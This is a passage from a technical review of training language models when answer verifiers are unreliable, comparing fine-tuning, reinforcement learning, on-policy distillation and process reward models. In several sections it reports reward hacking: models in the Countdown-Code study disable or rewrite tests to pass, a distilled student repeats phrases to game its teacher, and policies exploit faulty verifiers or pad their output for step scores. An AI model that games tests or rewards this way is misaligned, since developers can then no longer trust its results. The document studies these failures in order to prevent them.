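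The examples can come from people, a stronger model or the policy itself. Expert writing is the most independent source, but *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, notes that it is costly and hard to scale. Most developers therefore copy a stronger model's traces, which are its full written solutions, including the reasoning. In rejection sampling, the policy generates many responses, and only those that pass a filter, such as an answer checker, a PRM or a human reader, are kept.

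A filter is also a kind of verifier. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, with the filter's decision as the reward. But the developer applies this reward only once, before training starts.

Suppose a quarter of the sampled responses are correct, and the filter accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. It keeps correct responses amounting to 20% of the samples and wrong ones amounting to 7.5%, so 27% of the resulting dataset is wrong. The policy will learn from those mistakes, but their share of the dataset stays at 27% however long training runs. Unlike reinforcement learning, SFT does not score the policy's own outputs during training, so it cannot reward the policy for finding responses that the filter wrongly accepts.

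This protection lasts for one round of rejection sampling. Many developers repeat the process with the updated policy. If the first round taught the policy a mistake that the filter accepts, the second dataset will contain more examples of that mistake.

### Reasoning traces before weak rewards

The most detailed evidence on what SFT contributes when rewards are poor comes from Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and weakened the supervision in three ways:

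- *Scarce data.* The policy trained on as few as eight problems.
- *Noisy rewards.* For a set share of the problems, the researchers replaced the right answer with the model's own most common wrong one.
- *Proxy rewards.* The policy earned reward for agreeing with its own majority answer or for self-certainty, with no answer key.

The Qwen models did well on mathematics and science, which probably featured heavily in their earlier training. They kept improving with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while the Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. Only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics gained from majority voting, and self-certainty led to collapse in every case.

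The models that failed quickly maximised their training reward. Trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model, took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama also fitted wrong answers almost as fast as right ones, which suggests it was memorising.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that separates the two groups before reinforcement learning begins, and settled on *reasoning faithfulness*. Response diversity did not separate them, since Llama's responses were more varied. To measure faithfulness, a judge model checks whether the written reasoning in each response is consistent with the final answer and sufficient to justify it. This does not measure whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's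 correct answers followed from the written reasoning.

The researchers then tried to improve the weaker model by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. They also did both kinds of fine-tuning on a copy of the model that had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all four resulting models with reinforcement learning under three separate conditions: eight problems, 70% wrong answers, and majority voting.

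With eight problems or majority voting, only the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved substantially. With 70% wrong answers, the traces helped only the model also trained on the mathematical text, which did best in all three settings. Fine-tuning on traces also raised faithfulness and delayed the point at which the reward levelled off. The Qwen models generalised without this step, so the conclusion that traces are "necessary" applies only to a small Llama model on mathematics.

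These results support SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning but provide little evidence about whether it could be a replacement. In every successful case, reinforcement learning on the weak reward followed the fine-tuning and produced the measured gains. The researchers had also kept only traces with correct final answers, so the method relied on an answer check at the start. The benefit of preparation may also fade. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) found that starting from a fine-tuned model helped most early in reinforcement learning and less as training continued.

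### Limits of the demonstrator

A policy that only imitates has no direct way to surpass its examples. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tested this with small models that reason in images, one frame at a time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations with unnecessary detours brought little improvement. Reinforcement learning removed the detours, and in most settings it matched or beat fine-tuning on optimal demonstrations. On word problems, a 130-million-parameter model scored 84.6% after reinforcement learning and 39.0% after imitating optimal solutions. On the Expressions task, reinforcement learning taught the models to take smaller steps over more frames, with fewer errors in each frame. Rejection sampling partly overcomes the limit of imitation by selecting the policy's best attempts, but it needs a filter that can identify them.

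Imitation also leaves the policy unprepared for its own mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) explains that a student trained on a teacher's solutions only sees situations that the teacher gets into. After an early error that the teacher would never make, the student faces unfamiliar situations, where it is more likely to make further errors. If a policy has a 1% chance of entering an unfamiliar situation at each step, it will do so in about 63% of 100-step solutions (1 − 0.99^100). Long agent tasks are therefore hard for SFT.

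Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. Even fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered responses made it worse at following instructions, perhaps because each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour and these differences add up.

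### Inherited shortcuts

A policy copies its demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how few bad examples it takes for a model to pick up cheating. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can earn the reward honestly or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Because the puzzle is simple arithmetic, the researchers could tell exactly which attempts were cheating.

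The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Many developers filter such data this way. But o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats. They fine-tuned several models on this dataset and then trained them with GRPO, using the same test as the reward.

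Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, some of the others also began to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its responses when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85% under ordinary sampling. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheats to 5% was enough to raise Llama-3.2-3B's rate to about 80%.

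The examples also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a particular way of cheating. When it cheated, it almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating without demonstrations always changed the target. Cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that a judge model identified as cheats rose from 3% to 38%.

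On the original task, the models almost never cheated after fine-tuning alone. Cheating took over during reinforcement learning, when the faulty test began to reward it. A developer who had stopped after SFT would have avoided most of the damage, which supports using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. SFT is riskier as preparation for reinforcement learning, particularly if the same verifier filters the data and supplies the reward, because the reward will later reinforce the examples that slip through the filter.

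When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the cheats before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the reward was still faulty. The policy also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. This required checking the data perfectly, but only once. A developer might be able to do that for 16,000 examples but not for every rollout of a training run.

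### Imitation and reinforcement on the same data

Comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning on the same training problems have given more mixed results than the widely repeated slogan "SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises" suggests. The slogan comes from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues (2025), which compared the methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, as *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) recounts.

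Some results favour reinforcement learning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained two models to find the best explanation for a set of facts. Qwen3-4B did better on every held-out task when trained using GRPO with a correctness reward than using SFT on machine-written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO on 9 of the 11 tasks. Model size may also matter. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), SFT was slightly ahead for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning did better at 1.5 and 3 billion.

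Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with about 8,500 competition problems:

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.5% | 44.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 42.1% |

The differences are small, but SFT alone did best outside mathematics, contrary to the slogan that RL generalises while SFT memorises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found SFT ahead of GRPO on five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same prompts, though not the same amount of computation. It reports that stopping too early can hide the benefits of SFT, because performance on other subjects may dip before it recovers, and that fine-tuning on reasoning can weaken a model's safety training. *Rethinking "RL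 Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) found similar mathematical ability from both methods with the same number of prompts, but proved for a simplified model that reinforcement learning generalises to unfamiliar prompts.

Most of these studies used tasks with checkable answers, so they compare SFT with reinforcement learning on a good reward. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) comes closer to the case of an unreliable verifier. It used reinforcement learning, with verifier models in place of labelled answers, to teach Qwen3-8B to reason about images, and compared this with fine-tuning the same model on outputs that the verifier had scored at 0.7 or higher. Reinforcement learning scored 44.0% against 38.3% for SFT on one spatial benchmark and 69.5% against 64.5% on another, with little difference in counting. An imperfect verifier was thus more useful as a reward than as a filter, at least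 where the policy did not learn to exploit it. A fair test of the argument for SFT would repeat this comparison with a verifier that the policy can exploit.

### A teacher in place of a verifier

On-policy distillation keeps the dense feedback of SFT but applies it to the policy's own attempts. The policy, here called the student, writes a rollout. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of token y_t is

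A_t = log( π_teacher(y_t | earlier text) / π_student(y_t | earlier text) )

Training lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher assigns less probability than the student does, and raises it for tokens that the teacher assigns more. On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's behaviour departs from the teacher's. The formula resembles the token reward of an implicit PRM, but it requires no outcome labels. It takes only one forward pass of the teacher over the text, and the rollout can be incomplete.

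In the flawed pens solution, if the student gave "86" a probability of 0.3 after "12 × 8 =" and the teacher gave it 0.003, the advantage would be log(0.01), or −4.6. The "10" in the second line would also get a negative advantage. The final "76" would get roughly zero, because both models would give it a high probability after "86 − 10 =". The method therefore penalises both mistakes, although an answer checker would give the solution full marks.

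Thinking Machines cites the following results from Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both later methods started from a model fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

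In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a fine-tuned model from 60% to 70% on the same competition in about 150 steps. It estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. On-policy distillation also repaired most of the damage from training on company documents. With the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a version trained on a mix of documents and chat data recovered from 79% to 83% on instruction following and kept its new knowledge.

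Thinking Machines called this reward "unhackable", because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. But the teacher scores each token given the student's earlier text, so the student can influence the scores through what it writes. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of rollouts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. In one rollout, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After enough repetitions, the teacher also assigns a high probability to the next one, so the two models' predictions nearly match even though the text is worthless. Sixteen repetitions cut the measured divergence by a factor of 63.

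*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with Qwen3-4B as the teacher of a smaller base model. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit, compared with 2.1% of the teacher's. A teacher that writes good responses can therefore be unreliable at evaluating a student's. Excluding rollouts that reached the limit reduced the problem, as did fine-tuning the student on good examples first.

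Even when training went well, it did not expand the set of problems the student could solve. With a different teacher, Cui and colleagues raised a student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But given up to 1,024 attempts, the original student could solve every problem that the trained one solved. A stronger teacher does not always help either. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher failed because its writing style differed too much from the student's.

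On-policy distillation also never checks whether the teacher is right. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) examined prompts that a teacher solved less than half the time. The teacher's most confident answer was wrong for 84% of these prompts in programming and 61% in mathematics. The team therefore had the teacher attempt each prompt three times during training, and used its feedback only if a verifier accepted at least two attempts. Otherwise, the student learned from the verifier through GRPO. This beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all six combinations of subject and model size. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) also improved results by using a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher.

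Both remedies require a verifier, which distillation was supposed to make unnecessary. Distillation often relied on one already, as it did when the AllSpark Team trained its teachers with GRPO on verified rewards. On-policy distillation is therefore most useful to developers who can use a model that someone else has already trained well. The developer of the strongest model in a field has no such teacher. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes using a copy of the student as the teacher after it has read a reference solution or a written critique. The quality of the training then depends on whoever supplies the solution or critique.

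## The case for using step scores only where the verifier is silent

Some remedies for on-policy distillation use a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher, and the same method can be used to decide when to trust a PRM. Developers who take this approach use the outcome verifier's rewards wherever it accepts some rollouts in a group and rejects others. They use a PRM only where the verifier gives every rollout the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. This limits how much of the training the PRM's mistakes can affect.

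### How VeriGate works

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) built this switch into GRPO in *VeriGate*. They first found that for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, every rollout from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed. The share was 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass through the training data with ordinary GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

VeriGate treats each group of rollouts in one of three ways:

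- If the verifier accepts some rollouts and rejects others, VeriGate uses the ordinary GRPO advantages and ignores the PRM.
- If the verifier accepts every rollout, the rewards produce no update, because the policy already seems to solve the prompt.
- If the verifier rejects every rollout, the PRM scores each step, and VeriGate computes advantages from those scores.

In the last case, VeriGate first uses the common method of summing the PRM's scores from each step onward:

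c_(i,j) = r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,S)

Here r_(i,j) is the PRM's score for step j of rollout i, and S is the number of steps in that rollout. The sum gives a step credit for what follows it, since a step may look good and lead nowhere. VeriGate then compares the sums within the group:

A_(i,j) = (c_(i,j) − mean(c)) / std(c)

The mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all rollouts in the group, and every token in a step gets that step's advantage.

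Suppose a group contains two attempts at the pens problem, whose answer is 76, and both fail. With these hypothetical PRM scores, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | PRM score | Future sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout: 12 × 8 = 96 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +1.70 |
| First rollout: 96 − 10 = 86 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Second rollout: 12 × 8 = 86 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Second rollout: 86 − 20 = 66 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.57 |

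VeriGate makes the correct product more likely and the other three lines less likely.

Summing also tends to favor earlier steps, because they have more later scores to add. In the second rollout, the error is in the first line, but the second line gets the larger penalty. If a solution had three steps that each scored 0.5, the sums would be 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Normalized on their own, they would give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, although no step is better than another. Comparing each step only with steps at the same position in other rollouts would remove this bias.

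### Results on mathematics

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues. One comparison method dropped the verifier and multiplied the PRM's step scores into a single reward for each rollout. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy in percent, and the last column is a simple average over all six benchmarks.

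| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the verifier | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO with the verifier | 71.8 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| PRM product as the whole reward | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| PRM product with the gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without future sums | 70.9 | 38.4 | 21.7 | 25.3 |
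| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

The gate has the largest effect on accuracy. Using the PRM as the whole reward cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%, and adding only the gate restored it to 71.0%. The full method's step-by-step advantages added about one more point. Without future sums, these advantages did worse on average than the crude product with the gate, so the sums seem to help despite their bias towards early steps.

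VeriGate's advantage over verifier-only training is less certain. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no PRM, beat VeriGate on MATH-500. VeriGate's overall average was higher only because of AMC, a set of American competition problems. Dr. GRPO was about one point ahead over the other five benchmarks.

VeriGate raised the average score over GRPO by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's summary reports improvements in average accuracy of about 20% and 12%, but these figures are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. About 70% of the larger model's 12% figure comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or from two correct answers out of 30 to three. On GSM8K, the larger model scored 92.3% with either method.

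The PRM may also be least accurate on the problems where VeriGate uses it, which by design are only those the policy currently fails. Its scores matched the correctness of answers fairly well on MATH-500, but on DAPO-MATH it gave many correct solutions low scores.

To study such problems, Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH prompts on which every rollout still failed after one pass of GRPO, and trained the smaller model on these alone. On GSM8K, the model scored 49.4% with GRPO, 64.5% with the PRM product and 68.0% with VeriGate. On MATH-500, it scored 20.0% with GRPO, and the PRM product did slightly better than VeriGate, at 36.4% against 35.0%. But the verifier's reward on the hard training problems stayed close to zero with all three methods, so the PRM's feedback made the policy better at easier problems without enabling it to solve the ones it was trained on.

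The researchers also scored the trained policies' responses with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in this training. Responses from the policy trained on the PRM product averaged 0.51 from the training PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. Responses from the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. VeriGate thus fitted its policy less closely to the scoring of one PRM, though the verifier accepted under 2% of the answers from either policy.

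An alternative to the gate is to combine the two signals on every prompt. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that rewards a weighted mix of the average step score and the correctness of the answer. Such a mix can reward a wrong answer more than a right one. With a weight of 0.7 on the step score and 0.3 on correctness, a wrong answer with an average step score of 0.9 gets 0.63, while a right answer with an average of 0.3 gets 0.51. When Agrawal and colleagues added the verifier's reward to every step score, giving that reward more weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

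### What the invariance proof covers

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if every future sum in a group changes from c to a × c + b, where a is positive and a and b are the same for all steps. Training therefore does not reinforce a stylistic habit that raises all the sums for a prompt equally.

The proof applies to the sums, not to the PRM's raw scores. If a confident tone raises every step score by 0.1, the first sum in a two-step rollout rises by 0.2 and the second by only 0.1, so the advantages change. In the pens example, the penalty for the wrong product shrinks from −0.28 to −0.13.

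The proof also does not cover tricks that appear in only some rollouts, as any trick does when the policy first finds it. If the second pens rollout opened with an empty remark that the PRM scored 0.9, the remark would get an advantage of +1.42, while the correct product in the first rollout would get only +0.98. Zheng and colleagues warn that step scores encourage this kind of padding, and summing the scores increases the reward for it.

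Ordinary GRPO already has the same invariance for whole-rollout rewards, so the proof does not explain why VeriGate led to less exploitation of its PRM than training on the PRM product did.

### Silence is not error

The gate detects only whether the verifier is silent, so a false positive can make VeriGate ignore the PRM. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them. VeriGate then ignores the PRM and gives the accepted wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, it accepts at least one in 57% of the groups that contain no right answer (1 − 0.9^8), which are the groups that most need the PRM.

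The gate does not protect against an exploited verifier either. Once every response contains a phrase that makes the judge accept wrong answers, every rollout earns full reward, and VeriGate applies no step scores to the group. For the same reason, it does not correct unsound reasoning that leads to right answers.

False negatives are a partial exception. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, including right ones, as sometimes happened in the training run Xu and colleagues examined, the gate opens and a good PRM could give the correct steps some credit. But if the checker accepts even one right answer, VeriGate penalises the answers it rejected, including any that are right.

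When a sound verifier rejects every attempt in a group, developers can also try to produce a success instead of scoring the failures. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) samples further attempts with a rationale as guidance, and the verifier checks them. This is more likely to find a success than the same number of extra unguided attempts if guidance raises the success rate per attempt. For example, if an unguided attempt succeeds 2% of the time and a guided one 20%, sixteen unguided attempts include a success 28% of the time, while eight unguided and eight guided attempts include one 86% of the time. This approach needs no PRM, but it needs guidance that makes the problem easier.

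### Yes/no questions about an agent's actions

A silent verifier is a bigger problem for agents, which may take dozens of actions before a single check of the result. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the first round of training, all eight rollouts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks.

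An agent's steps are also harder to label than lines of mathematics. *AgentPRM* (2025) points out that actions aren't clearly right or wrong, since an agent that clicks the wrong button can go back. Step rewards for agents therefore usually measure progress. For example, Web-Shepherd, cited in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), scores web navigation against a checklist of subgoals.

Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, needs no step labels. It uses a decision model, a general-purpose model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. The model reads the task and a log of the episode and estimates, for each action, the probability that it made progress. The method then computes

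step credit = (probability − group mean) / standard deviation

total advantage = GRPO advantage + w × step credit

where w sets the weight of the step credit. Unlike VeriGate, DM-PRM adds this credit to every group, including those where the verifier distinguishes success from failure. It also credits each action only for its own step, without summing later scores.

The table gives success rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. GiGPO and GraphGPO are existing methods that assign credit to each step by comparing rollouts that pass through the same state.

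| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are large, and on ALFWorld they appeared in all three training runs. Most of the WebShop test goals also occurred in training, but on a separate set of unseen goals DM-PRM still reached 77.0%, compared with 69.2% for GRPO, with one run each. Scoring an ALFWorld run cost less than $20.

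DM-PRM provides a signal when the verifier gives none. In the nine ALFWorld groups with no success, moving somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth of steps by credit. But the quality of the judgment matters. When Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule that rewarded any valid action with a new effect, the agent learned to look around and examine things. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM.

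Even good scores can train an agent badly if they are compared with the wrong baseline. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. If the baseline is the average for all steps and the standard deviation were 0.2, an average purchase would get a credit of −0.6 and an average search +1.3. In a trial run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 of 128 in three rounds. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches.

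DM-PRM still depends on a sound final check. The GRPO part of the advantage comes from that check, and the log given to the decision model ends with whether the episode succeeded. In ALFWorld, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in step scores, while the kind of action explained 39%. But the WebShop question includes an instruction to treat the purchased product as the right one if the episode succeeded. If the final check accepted a wrong purchase, the decision model would tend to approve the steps that led to it.

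### Testing the pivotal steps

A judge can also choose which steps to examine without deciding how much credit they deserve. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work in this way. Their method, ProVer, has three stages:

1. *Propose.* A judge model compares a successful rollout with failed ones for the same task and picks a segment of up to four actions that may explain the difference.
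2. *Verify.* The method restores the environment to its state just before the segment and samples eight fresh continuations from the policy. It does the same from the state just after the segment.
3. *Credit.* If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the method adds the difference to the advantage of the tokens in the segment.

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. ProVer does not divide by the standard deviation, so each successful rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If two of eight continuations succeed from before the segment and six of eight from after it, the success rate rises by 0.5. The tokens in the segment then get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the rollout keeps 0.75.

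Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, in which an agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The table gives average success rates in percent for Qwen3.5 policies of two sizes.

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch, where a judge labels actions directly | 54.3 | 62.3 |
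| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra rollouts alone did not help, and neither did testing random segments, which gave the larger policy an average of 59.7%. The judge's choice of segment therefore matters, but the judge need not be the strongest available. Using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge produced better policies than using GPT-5.4 in all three environments. The differences between methods are somewhat uncertain, because Jung and colleagues repeated the evaluations three times but do not report repeated training runs.

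Eight continuations also give a noisy estimate. ProVer keeps positive differences and discards negative ones, so a segment that has no effect still gets an average bonus of about 0.10 by chance if the policy succeeds half the time from either point.

ProVer cannot help in a silent group because it needs at least one success to examine. Jung and colleagues applied it only to groups with one to three successes out of eight. It also relies completely on the final check to identify the successful rollout and score every continuation. Suppose a coding agent passes by editing the tests. Continuations from before the edit would rarely pass and continuations from after it would nearly always pass, so the edit would earn a bonus close to 1 if the judge selected it. The judge might choose another segment, since its instructions ask for actions worth reinforcing.

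### Rewarding useful facts

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses the group's own successes and failures to score the facts that a search agent collects. The agent, FactAgent, can search, record facts from the results, or answer. After a group of rollouts, the method merges facts with the same meaning and estimates the usefulness of each:

utility = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − group success rate

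Here N is the number of rollouts that recorded the fact, and S is the number of those that succeeded. The added constants keep one lucky success from counting too much. If two of six rollouts succeed, and a fact is recorded in both of them and in one failed rollout, its utility is 2.5/4 − 0.33, or about 0.29. The agent earns a reward when it adds such a fact to its store, and 20% of that reward goes to the search that found it.

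A 7-billion-parameter FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the best baseline, ReSearch. Without the step rewards, FactAgent fell to 40.5%, and on questions that require several facts it fell from 45.8% to 31.4%. The drop to 40.5% somewhat exaggerates the benefit of step rewards, because Search-R1, another agent trained only on outcomes, reached 43.2%. The result also depends on the weight of the step rewards, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered accuracy to 45.2%.

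When every rollout fails, the formula no longer measures usefulness. S and the group success rate are both zero, so the utility is 0.5/(N + 1). A fact that one rollout recorded gets 0.25, and a fact that five recorded gets 0.08. The method then rewards the agent for recording any new fact, whether or not it is true or relevant, and rewards the rarest facts most. When the final check accepts a wrong answer, facts that lead to that answer get high utility.

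In some tasks, the environment provides evidence about individual steps that is independent of the final check. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* uses syntax errors and crashes to correct the advantage of individual steps. These errors can be detected even when every rollout fails, and they do not depend on the quality of the test suite. But code that runs without an error can still do the wrong thing, so the final check has to catch those mistakes.

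## Whether a process reward model knows more than the verifier it replaces

A PRM can replace an unreliable verifier only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions and a PRM accepts 20%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 2% of wrong solutions, so even this weaker PRM rejects four out of five of the verifier's false positives. But if the PRM was trained on the verifier's labels, it may accept nearly all of those false positives, and its overall accuracy can still be the same.

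### How verifier errors reach Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo step labels record how often the verifier accepts continuations from a step, so its errors enter the labels directly. A short derivation gives the size of the effect for errors that are random and independent across continuations. Let q be the chance that a continuation really ends in a right answer, f the verifier's false-positive rate and g its false-negative rate. The expected soft label is then

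q × (1 − g) + (1 − q) × f = f + J × q

because J = 1 − f − g. As long as J is positive, a step with a higher chance of success gets a higher expected label. Random errors compress the scale but preserve the ranking. With the judge model from the survey by Gupta and Joshi (f = 0.336, J = 0.50), true chances of 0.25 and 0.75 become expected labels of 0.46 and 0.71.

The ranking holds only on average, because a label based on eight continuations varies by chance. In this example, separating the two steps equally well would take nearly five times as many continuations with the judge as with a perfect verifier.

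Hard labels are affected more, because one false acceptance is enough for a step to pass. A step that cannot lead to a correct answer (q = 0) passes with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false acceptance rate of f = 0.05, that probability is 34% for N = 8 continuations and 81% for N = 32.

Requiring two acceptances out of eight would cut the 34% to 6%. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their PRMs got worse at both selecting solutions and finding errors as they raised the threshold from one acceptance in eight to seven. This is probably because a stricter threshold also rejects sound steps on problems the model seldom solves. Their experiments used known answers and added no noise, so the best threshold for a faulty checker may be higher.

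Real verifier errors also cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which failures within groups of eight rollouts had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means a group's errors always occur together. Shared difficulty may explain part of this. If all eight continuations of a hopeless step reach the same wrong answer, a deterministic checker gives them all the same verdict. The step passes 5% of the time, but when it does, its soft label is 1. Neither more continuations nor a stricter threshold can remove this error.

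Soft and hard labels both reproduce the verifier's exploitable errors. For example, the faulty verifier that rewarded the word "python" accepts every continuation once a step contains that word, so both labels are 1 whether or not the mathematics is correct.

Scoring steps by progress favors the exploit even more. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and, independently, uses the word in 10% of its responses. The expected soft label at the start is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A step that contains the word raises it to 1, a gain of 0.72. A sound step that raises the chance of solving the problem to 50% raises the label only to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, a gain of 0.27. A PRM trained on these gains would rate the exploit far above the sound step.

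PRMs trained only on a verifier's verdicts about whole solutions inherit the verifier's mistakes. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on such verdicts and proves that its ideal score for an unfinished solution estimates the chance of a correct final answer. The method labels each step by the relative change in this score from the previous step. But "correct" here means passing the check that labelled the training solutions, so wrong solutions that pass the check also count as correct.

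### What outcome data can teach in principle

When the verifier's verdicts are right, outcome data can be nearly as informative as step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The result requires data that covers the situations the new policy will encounter.

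Their method starts with recorded episodes that each have only a total reward R. It searches for a function r that gives every step a reward, so that the step rewards in each episode add up to its total. To do this, it minimises the following sum over all episodes, where H is the number of steps:

Σ (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²

Any training algorithm that needs step rewards can then use r.

Even if r gets an episode's total right, it could overrate an early step and underrate a later one. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can be detected if many episodes pass through the same intermediate state, because different beginnings then occur with different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination make the total wrong in another.

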